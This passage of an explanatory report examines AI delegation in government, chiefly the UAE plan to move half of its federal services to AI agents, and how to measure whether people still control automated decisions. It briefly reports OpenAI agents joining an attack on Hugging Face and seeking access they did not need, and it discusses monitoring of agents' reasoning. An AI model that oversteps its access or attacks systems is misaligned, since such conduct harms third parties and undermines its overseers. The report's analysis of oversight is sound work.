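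None of this rules out hidden aims. A model's written reasoning may omit things that affect what it does, and METR relied on an AI system to read most of that reasoning. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answers to those questions would be the most likely to reveal a lasting aim.

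Researchers could look for a wrong goal by giving the same model solvable tasks in many settings, some with no score to win, and checking whether it still tried to gain access it didn't need. They can't do this with the model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. This is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents the company's own researchers from using the model.

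## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half its government on AI agents

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies on the Persian Gulf, plans to delegate decisions to AI across its whole federal government, while most institutions delegate one kind of decision at a time. On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that 50% of federal sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The plan covers federal work such as issuing passports, residency permits and work permits. The emirates, including Dubai and Abu Dhabi, run many everyday services themselves and have their own AI programmes.

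### Who runs it, and what exists so far

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and the president's brother, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the committee carrying it out. The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the new system, according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency. It will also consider quality of implementation and mastery of AI, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. Promotion for ordinary staff depends partly on AI training.

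A minister who converts a service quickly gets credit within the two years, but the harm from a bad conversion may appear later or in another ministry. A minister who rightly keeps AI out of a service gets no credit on the measure of speed. The measure of quality could correct for this, but each ministry's own team sets its targets and indicators, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026).

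Much of the plan has been announced but not yet carried out. By September the government had finished a first phase of training staff and assessing services, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*.

| Part of the plan | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| About 140 AI assistants at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs | In use by May |
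| Agents for procurement, tax audits, customer service and IT support | Launched in May |
| Cabinet AI Advisor, 32 assistants that review laws and policies for ministers | Unveiled in September |
| "Control tower" that monitors every federal agent | In operation by October, according to the AI minister |
| Overall strategy, and FedAI, a shared platform for building and running agents | Approved by the Cabinet on 25 November |
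| Mira, an assistant that completes transactions for the public | Due from March 2027, with all services by the end of that year |
| 50% of sectors, services and operations | Due by April 2028 |

The agents launched in May mostly help staff. The procurement agent supports purchasing teams, and the customer service agent finds information for the employees who answer the public, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026). These agents are evidence that the government uses AI widely, but not that agents already make its decisions.

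### What "50%" could mean

In April the government promised agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". By November its target was "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) translates the government's Arabic term for the technology as "assistive artificial intelligence". Software that fills in a permit application and software that grants the permit could both count towards the target. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, says that 50% is achievable if it means services that AI assists, but that full autonomy in complex areas is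 much harder.

It also matters whether the target counts services or requests. Suppose a ministry offers ten services, and passport renewals account for 900,000 of the million requests it handles each year. Moving its five least-used services to AI would reach 50% of services but affect under 6% of requests. Moving only passport renewals would affect 90% of requests but miss a target of 50% of services.

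Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, said the 50% target came from a review of all government services. Officials found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. To convert half of all services, the government would have to convert about 71% of those it considers suitable, which leaves limited room to exclude any that prove less suitable than they looked.

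The strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%. A ministry that already gets 95% of cases right can't become 90% more accurate, but it could make 90% fewer errors, going from 5% of cases to 0.5%. To show this, it would have to know its error rate from before it started using agents.

### Approval, audit and appeal

Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that Al Olama has announced one firm limit: no AI agent may make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood. If ministries follow it, this rule would stop agents from making the kinds of decisions that did the most harm in Robodebt.

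The rule's scope is unclear. Work and residency permits are among the first services planned for Mira, and most people in the UAE are foreigners who need a permit to stay. Refusing a permit clearly affects a livelihood, but renewing one rarely does harm. The rule would make sense if agents could approve permits but had to pass every possible refusal to a person, as Medicare's vendors must. It isn't clear from Al Olama's published remarks whether it works that way. It is also unclear how the rule applies to the tax audit agent, because an audit can badly hurt a small business even if a human inspector makes every later decision.

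Officials have described monitoring in more detail. Every federal agent must connect to the control tower, which logs its actions and written reasoning, and both people and other agents audit the logs. This is better tracking than at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which couldn't identify the medical records its staff had created with AI. But the UAE government hasn't said how many logs people read or what they have found. The logs show what an agent did, but auditors still need evidence from outside the logs to judge whether it was right.

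Members of the public will have some control over their own requests. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026), Mira may ask users to check their details and approve a step, and the responsible government body will still have to act on some procedures. Users can correct a wrong address when they check their details, but they can't see how the ministry's own agent will assess the application.

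The government has said much less about appeals. The UAE constitution lets individuals take administrative disputes with the federal government to federal courts, but the announcements of the plan don't explain how someone would learn that an agent had handled their case, get the reasons for the decision or reach an official who could change it. Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying that an institution that deploys an agent is responsible if the agent harms a citizen. However, WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes nearly the same words to Gabon's digital minister, who spoke on the same panel, so the UAE's position on responsibility is less clear than the Gulf News quote suggests.

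### What people could gain

Someone who needs a government service often has to work out which authority provides it, then send documents that another authority already holds. Mira, the government's AI assistant, is meant to find the right service, reuse those documents and follow the request to the end. At its launch, officials showed it guiding a worker in Tagalog, according to The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026). This would help foreign workers who can't easily read an official form in Arabic or English.

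Government bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). If AI agents saved people two minutes on each, the public would gain about 10 million hours a year. The industry minister said AI saved his department about 14,600 staff hours a year, roughly the working time of eight people. A ministry that counted only its own staff's hours would therefore miss most of the benefit.

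Agents could also make it harder for officials to abuse small powers. A clerk who controls a queue can favour a friend, ask a stranger for one more document or hint at a gift. Sheikh Mohammed once had the doors removed from the offices of officials in charge of services, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026). Software that applies the same rules to everyone at any hour leaves even less room for favouritism. But clerks can also use their discretion to make an exception for someone with a good reason, and software can treat some groups worse than others. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that bias is a particular concern in a population with so many languages and cultures, and that governments must keep auditing their models after launch.

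The case for AI is strong for simple renewals, because the rules are clear and an official can reverse most mistakes. Making people wait for a clerk to copy their details is delegating too little. FedAI should also lower costs, because ministries can share an agent instead of each paying for its own.

### When workflows depend on one another

A hospital that tests one AI system can usually compare it with doctors who don't use it. A government that converts many workflows at once also has to consider how they affect each other. In Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in *Beware of Government by AI*, who call the UAE plan reckless, one imagined victim is a migrant worker who loses his residency because a system can't read his employer's filings. With several agents involved, it might happen like this:

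1. The labour ministry's agent misreads the filing and records the worker's permit as expired.
2. The identity authority's agent relies on that record and recommends refusing to renew his residency.
3. A health agent sees that he has no valid residency and cancels his appointment.

The second and third agents acted correctly on the information they had, so someone auditing the agents separately would find only one error. An official who looks up the worker would see three records that agree, but all three depend on the same mistake. Under the livelihood rule, a person should review the case before the refusal, but that person would also see an expired permit. Correcting the first record doesn't restore the appointment unless the systems are built to recalculate everything based on that record.

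In April the Cabinet adopted a policy of collecting data once and sharing it across government bodies. People will submit fewer documents, but a wrong entry will reach more of those bodies, and fewer people will look at the original.

Errors accumulate even when no single agent performs badly. If a case passes through *k* agents, each makes an independent error in a share *e* of cases, and any error spoils the outcome, then

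share of cases that end correctly = (1 − *e*)ᵏ

When a case passes through ten agents that are each right 99% of the time, it ends correctly about 90.4% of the time. Nearly one person in ten gets a wrong result, even though every ministry can truthfully report 99% accuracy. Later checks would reduce the number of wrong results if they used new evidence, such as a call to the employer.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh support their warning with past failures. In the Netherlands, a system that treated dual nationality as a risk factor contributed to roughly 35,000 families being falsely accused of childcare benefit fraud. In Arkansas and Idaho, algorithms cut some disabled people's home care by 20–50%. Each case involved one system in one agency, so these cases show how fast one fault can spread but not how agents in different ministries would interact. They also concerned benefits and care, where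 the UAE's livelihood rule, announced six months after the article, should keep the decision with a person.

### One supplier, many ministries

On 27 November the government named 17 companies as FedAI's first partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, IBM and Cohere. The list in WAM's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة* also includes the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and three of its companies, Inception42, Core42 and Presight, so ministries have fewer than 17 independent suppliers to choose from. Products from different companies can also share components. Agents built on Inception42's platform run through a Core42 system and appear inside Microsoft's Copilot, according to Zawya's *Inception42, Microsoft move agentic AI from pilots to government, enterprise operations*.

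Suppose 100 workflows are each down on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about one is down on an average day, and ten would practically never be down together. If they all rely on one component that fails on 1% of days, all 100 stop at once on three or four days a year. Average downtime is the same in both cases, so a ministry that measured only its own reliability could not tell which case it was in. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

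Small errors are harder to notice than an outage. If a model update makes agents slightly more likely to misread one kind of document, every ministry that uses the model could make the same mistake for months. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure.

FedAI has some protection against this. It accepts commercial and open-source models, and it can host open models inside the country, where no foreign company can switch them off. Its single gateway would also let officials block a faulty model everywhere at once, though a gateway failure could cut off every ministry. Changing models is still slow if staff have to retest each workflow, and many of those staff will have learned about AI from the companies whose products they must judge. WAM's *In presence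 of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) lists nine companies that are training federal employees, and seven of them are also FedAI partners.

The other fallback is people. Al Gergawi says AI does not replace them, and the plan is for 80,000 trained employees to produce as much as 800,000 would, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). But a government that needs fewer people for a task will probably let some of them move on. Suppose an office once had 500 clerks who each handled 20 requests a day, and agents now do the work with 100 clerks left. A five-day outage would leave 40,000 requests waiting. Other offices could lend staff unless their own agents had stopped too. The remaining clerks might also be out of practice, and those who left would have taken with them knowledge of exceptions and workarounds that nobody had written down.

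The government could limit these risks by converting related services at different times, running them on different models and processing a small share of cases by hand. These measures take time, but the plan rewards ministers for speed.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues consider what might happen if such delegation spread through most of society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Applied to governments, the argument runs roughly as follows:

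1. Governments serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and consent.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. Each step towards replacing people makes sense to whoever takes it, and those who hold back fall behind.
4. People whom institutions no longer need have little leverage with which to regain their influence.

The losses could occur, and reinforce each other, even if no AI system has a misaligned goal of its own. People who earn less have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their incomes.

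States with large oil revenues offer a partial test of whether governments serve people because they need them, since these states depend less on taxing their people. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tend to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that rising resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. Established institutions can apparently survive when a government comes to need its people's taxes less.

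The UAE supports the premise only in part, more as a claim about people's influence over government than as a claim about their welfare. It has no personal income tax, and citizens on lists approved by the rulers elect half of the Federal National Council, a largely advisory body. Even so, the government provides extensive services and reports 92% satisfaction with the most important ones. Its rulers may want to govern well, and they also compete for foreign workers and investors who could go elsewhere. A government can evidently treat people well when they have little formal power over it, but they also have little means of making it continue, especially the foreign residents, who have no vote.

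Oil is also a weaker test than AI would be. Oil states still need people to teach, build, police and fight, and the UAE relies heavily on foreign labour. No state has yet been able to do without most human work, so there is no historical example of how one would behave.

AI has so far only slightly reduced the government's need for workers, judging by the industry ministry, where it saved about eight workers' worth of time. A tenfold rise in output per employee would reduce that need far more. Tax revenue could then fall too, since rich countries raise roughly half of it from wages, through income tax and social security contributions. Governments could tax AI companies' profits instead, but they would then have more reason to listen to those companies.

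Governments also need officials to carry out their orders, and officials can refuse, delay or leak. Agents that always obeyed would remove this check, though it isn't very reliable. Robodebt continued for years despite early legal warnings. Agents don't always obey either. OpenAI found that some of its own agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

**Is each step locally sensible?** The UAE plan fits this premise well. Faster renewals help people, ministers gain from adopting AI early, and Ranjan expects other Gulf states to feel pressure to match the UAE. On international rules for AI, Al Olama said that a country that accepts limits is at a disadvantage if its adversary doesn't. But the UAE has excluded 30% of services for now, which shows that a government can refuse steps that would save it money. A few leaders chose the policy and could reverse it, unlike a drift that nobody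 controls.

**Is lost influence hard to regain?** People have stopped harmful systems before. Courts halted the algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho, Australia ended Robodebt, and the Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal. In each case, people outside the system, such as judges, journalists and opposition politicians, were independent enough to challenge it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken those outsiders as it spreads through government. The past reversals don't show whether people could still stop a harmful system if that happened, because nearly all of these institutions still ran on human work at the time.

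### Objections and replies

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that extensive delegation could gradually reduce people's influence, but they point out that delegation alone doesn't make the loss permanent. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. This is a good reason not to treat the UAE plan as evidence of irreversible loss. It is less effective against the argument itself, which is about how those safeguards might weaken. They could remain in law after a ministry has lost the staff needed to use them.

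Another common objection is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would solve the problem by giving everyone an expert adviser to defend their interests. Kulveit replies in a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), that such answers tend to move the hard part of the problem elsewhere. A loyal adviser can help someone write an excellent complaint, but a government that doesn't need that person can still ignore it.

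The adviser also has to serve the interests of the person it advises. In The National's *Mira is a milestone* (2026), a former head of Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital government office, imagines personal agents negotiating with government agents on people's behalf. Mira, however, is provided by the government. It may be very good at renewing a residency permit, but someone whose permit the government has refused would be wise to get independent advice.

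A different criticism is that the argument misidentifies who would gain power. If agents reliably obey the people at the top of a government, those people gain influence while officials and the public lose it. This seems the more likely danger in the UAE, where power is already concentrated and the control tower will let the central government see what agents in every ministry are doing. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts. On average, the experts put the chance that AI-driven centralisation of power would cause catastrophic harm within five years at more than 10%, even with practical safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant over a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to society. These estimates are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and they cover every way AI might concentrate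 power, not just automating public services.

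## How to tell whether people still control a decision

The UAE's AI minister says no AI agent will make a decision that could affect someone's livelihood. Utah, Medicare and the Pentagon also promise that a person will decide, at least in some cases. But an official could keep that promise by signing files without reading them. People who want to rule this out usually ask for "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. There is still no agreed definition.

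### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), sets two necessary conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if either were different. One classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition because it was really detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The imaginary SNAP system that wears applicants down with requests for documents fails in a similar way, since it responds to the measured error rate and not to whether a family is eligible.

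The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose engineers know that a benefits system misreads irregular wages but assume that caseworkers will catch the errors. The caseworkers accept responsibility for the decisions but believe the software is nearly perfect. Nobody meets the condition, even though everyone is acting in good faith. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

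A caseworker who approves all 200 recommendations she receives each day without reading them adds nothing to tracking, because her answer is the same whatever the file contains. If the outcomes depend on the facts at all, it is because the software responds to them. She probably fails the tracing condition too. She may know that she will be blamed for a bad decision, but she cannot learn where the software goes wrong.

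People may still control these decisions, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require a person to approve each act. The software might follow the law closely, and the head of the agency might have measured its errors, limited it to suitable cases and accepted responsibility for the results. Both conditions could then hold, and the caseworker's signature would merely waste time. People can also lack control over decisions they do review, since even a conscientious reviewer who sees only the software's own summary may be unable to tell that it is wrong.

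The account doesn't specify whose reasons a system should follow. Robodebt followed the law badly but served the government's aim of recovering money fairly well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. An institution that applies their test therefore has to say first whose reasons its system should follow, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether the system passes.

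### Who takes the blame

Someone with little control over a system can still take most of the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed it or chose to use it.

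One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Cooling water was draining through a valve that had jammed open. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But a pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

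Operators are sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's idea can apply even when the operator is at fault, as long as the blame is out of proportion to the control the operator had. One way to judge this is to ask whether most careful people in the same position, with the same training and information, would have prevented the harm. If most would not, punishing the operator will do little to prevent another accident.

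Utah has promised not to discipline doctors merely because their names are on the AI's renewals. This keeps doctors from taking the blame for decisions they didn't control, but it doesn't settle who should be responsible for a renewal instead.

### Can requiring human review do harm?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they suggested that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information for themselves.

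Green argues that reviewers usually can't do what these policies expect. Judges could already overrule risk scores, but often did it poorly. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. He also finds it odd that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors.

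Green's more serious charge is that requiring human review can do harm by making a bad system look safe. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing if they exercised discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence partly because it would have been the same without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that must not change any.

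Review can also shift blame to lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. But his department had chosen to use the system, which he had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Human review can work, and Green's evidence doesn't rule that out. Arbitrators in the British breast screening study spared thousands of healthy women a recall, and about a tenth of the bail judges in the city Angelova studied did better than the risk score. A flawed tool can also be better than none. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people with AI did better on average than people alone, so banning every tool that needs correction could leave the public with worse decisions.

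Reviewers may not have to out-predict the machine either. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that people should normally defer to an AI system with a proven advantage, but hold back in four situations:

- The case lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- The reviewer knows something that the system probably did not consider.

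A benefits caseworker could more easily learn to recognise these situations than to make better decisions than the software on every claim. But the last one is easy to abuse. The weaker bail judges may well have thought they knew something that the score didn't include.

Green would keep human review, but he wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. These requirements could also become a formality, since an agency can write a persuasive justification as easily as a caseworker can sign a form. Even so, evidence of how well reviewers perform is easier to check than a promise that they will be careful.

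### What the law counts as review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. European data protection authorities say that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", as Green notes, so having someone sign each decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

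The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), closed a related loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

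A lender can therefore fall outside Article 22 only if its staff give real weight to factors other than the score. The court set no percentage for how often staff may follow the score, and that rate is an imperfect guide to whether they give other factors real weight. Staff who check every application carefully might still refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, because the score is usually right.

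Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in credit, public benefits and courts. The Act doesn't apply to military AI. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The Act also requires the institutions using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

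These duties concern what reviewers can do more than what they do. A provider could meet them with a clear display and a stop button even if the caseworker using the system approves everything. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

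Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The provision came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful in particular cases.

Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* summarises more detailed draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator. Reviewers must look at the decision while it can still be changed, be able to change it, know the system's limits, and take account of the relevant data. They must review every decision, because spot checks leave some people's cases unexamined. The caseworker who signs everything would not meet this standard. Neither would Utah's later phases, in which doctors review renewals only after the pharmacy has them, or not at all.

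A decision that fails this test can still be lawful, but the institution must tell people about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits.

Institutions can easily misjudge whether people still control their decisions. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many described their tools as supporting human decisions, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

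Britain's intelligence services have a much weaker test, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if no person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A caseworker who signs all 200 decisions they receive each day has that opportunity every time, so none of those decisions would count as entirely automated.

### Six things to measure

Most of these tests rely on words such as "meaningful" and "strongly", which an institution can interpret to suit itself more easily than it could a number.

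Software can log how long a reviewer keeps each file open and whether they look at the original documents or only at the AI's summary. The spread of times matters more than the average, because a reviewer who closes half the files within ten seconds and leaves the rest open while away from their desk may still have a reasonable average.

To check whether staff have the authority to overturn the AI, an agency can compare the number of steps needed to override its answer with the number needed to accept it, and track how often managers reverse overrides. Green mentions that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval to override its child welfare score. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the score easier than overriding it.

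**Reversals on appeal.** Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 100 people appeal and 80 win. The agency could report that 80% of appeals succeed or that appeals overturn 0.8% of refusals, but neither number is the error rate. If an audit found that 5% of the 9,900 unchallenged refusals were also wrong, there would be 575 wrongful refusals, and appeals would have corrected only 14% of them.

**Planted errors.** Airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. It records whether the screener spots the threat and then reveals that it was not real. A benefits agency could similarly change the wages in some of the AI's recommendations, see whether reviewers notice, and restore the correct figures before making any payments.

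Planting errors measures *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, without waiting for outcomes. The agency also needs cases in which it knows the AI is right, to measure *f*, the share of right answers that reviewers wrongly overturn. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A few dozen planted errors give only a rough estimate of *d*. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the true share could plausibly be from 56% to 81%.

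Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. A reviewer who finds a planted error every day has more reason to keep looking. But the planted errors must resemble the AI's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. This method also can't reveal a misaligned goal, because each file may still look reasonable.

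**Drills without the AI.** An office can process an ordinary day's work with the system switched off, then compare its accuracy and speed with a day when the system is on. Drills show whether staff could take over and whether the AI is improving their work. They are most informative if the office also measured its performance before it adopted the AI, as the Polish colonoscopy centres did.

**Power to change the goal or stop.** Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that people must also be able to reset those goals. A clinician at a Medicare vendor, for example, can reverse a denial but can't change the payment formula that rewards denials.

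An institution can record who is able to change the system's goal and how long it would take to stop the system and repair the decisions it has already made. It should also count how long it would take to discover a problem. OpenAI could have stopped its agents, but it didn't connect them to the attack on Hugging Face until nine days after the attack began.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of the AI's decisions that reviewers change, doesn't show how many errors they miss. Institutions often cite it because it is the easiest number to collect. Suppose reviewers change 100 of 10,000 decisions, an override rate of 1%, and every change corrects an error. They caught every error if the AI was wrong in 100 cases, but missed 900 if it was wrong in 1,000.

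Planted errors can tell the two apart. Reviewers who catch nearly all of them are probably working with an accurate system, while those who catch a tenth are probably missing a lot of real errors too. With *o* for the override rate and *e* for the AI's error rate, the relationship is

*o* = *ed* + *f*(1 − *e*), which gives *e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For the hasty reviewer from the benefits example, who catches 30% of errors, spoils 2% of right answers and overrides 3.12% of decisions, the formula gives an AI error rate of 1.12 / 28, or 4%. This estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in *f*. If the agency wrongly believed that *f* was 1%, it would estimate the AI's error rate at 7.3%. The estimate would also be wrong if planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. So the formula is useful for flagging possible problems, but it can't replace an audit.

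Requiring reviewers to override a minimum share of decisions would be worse than setting no minimum. According to Green, some guidance warns that regulators may treat a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. If an agency responded by requiring reviewers to change 5% of decisions, and the AI was wrong in only 1%, reviewers would have to overturn at least 400 correct decisions out of every 10,000 they reviewed.

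### The nine cases

In the table, "unpublished" means that neither the institution nor outside researchers appear to have released the information. Where there is no real appeals process, the appeals column gives other evidence of whether decisions were right.

| Case | Time and information | Authority to overturn | Appeals or later evidence | Planted errors | Work without the AI | Changing the goal or stopping |
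|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Full images | Radiologists decide every recall | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group | Experiment only: very experienced readers gave 46% correct ratings after wrong advice | Control groups in trials | Researchers in London corrected a threshold after about two weeks |
| Colonoscopy | Live video, with seconds to react | Doctor decides on every polyp | No trial results yet on cancers | Unpublished | Poland: detection of 22.4%, down from 28.4% | Hospital can switch the software off |
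| Utah renewals | AI's interview and dispensing record; minutes unpublished | Before the pharmacy acts in phase 1, afterwards in phase 2, on a sample in phase 3 | Reports of harm, but no routine follow-up | Unpublished | Unpublished | State has had at least one drug removed |
| Medicare's WISeR | Unpublished | Clinician reviews each denial, but the employer earns from denials | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished in the pilot states | Medicare can withhold payment or end a contract |
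| Bail | Written report; hearings usually under five minutes | Full; judges overrode 18% of recommendations in one city | Missed hearings and new arrests, for released defendants only | Unpublished | Dane County withheld the score at random | Court can change the cut-off or drop the score |
| US contracts and grants | VA staff had under 11 hours for 1,049 contract actions, before the AI tool existed | VA staff could object, once in no more than 255 characters | VA reinstated 100 of 535 terminated actions; a court overturned the grant terminations | Unpublished | Unpublished | DOGE staff wrote the prompts |
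| Military targeting | 20 seconds per target for Lavender, as reported; unpublished for Iran | Full on paper | Nobody can reverse a strike | Unpublished | Unpublished | Commanders can slow or stop the strikes |
| AI companies | People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged records a week | Automated monitors block actions; staff can pause work | Outside investigation of one incident | Unpublished | Unpublished | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
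| UAE government | Unpublished | People decide cases affecting livelihoods, but the scope is unclear | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Central gateway could block a faulty model |

The planted-errors column is almost empty. Researchers have tested how people respond to wrong advice in several fields, but none of these institutions has published a test of its own reviewers during ordinary work. Some may run such tests privately, and the Pentagon would have reasons to keep the results secret, but the public can't tell which institutions do.

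The fullest rows, for breast screening and bail, cover cases that outside researchers have been able to study. Bail also shows that people can control a decision without making it more accurate. Bail judges have more authority over the outcome than almost anyone else in the table, and most of them used it to make worse predictions. An institution that scores well on every measure of control has shown that its people could correct the AI, but it still has to show that their corrections help.

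Formal authority is the easiest condition to meet, because an institution can grant it with a sentence in a policy. An officer with 20 seconds per target and a doctor in the first phase of Utah's pilot can both say no, but they differ greatly in what they could know before deciding.

### What control costs

Reviewing every case takes a lot of staff. FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said his agency no longer had the resources to do it. His department oversees SNAP, but he was speaking about AI tools and agents in general, not benefit claims. He would keep agents' privileges and role to a minimum and monitor them continuously. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection at the same event wanted to keep humans in the loop.

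Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 100 full-time staff, while auditing a random sample of 3,000 for an hour each would take fewer than two. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the sample should contain about 60 errors, enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about half a percentage point.

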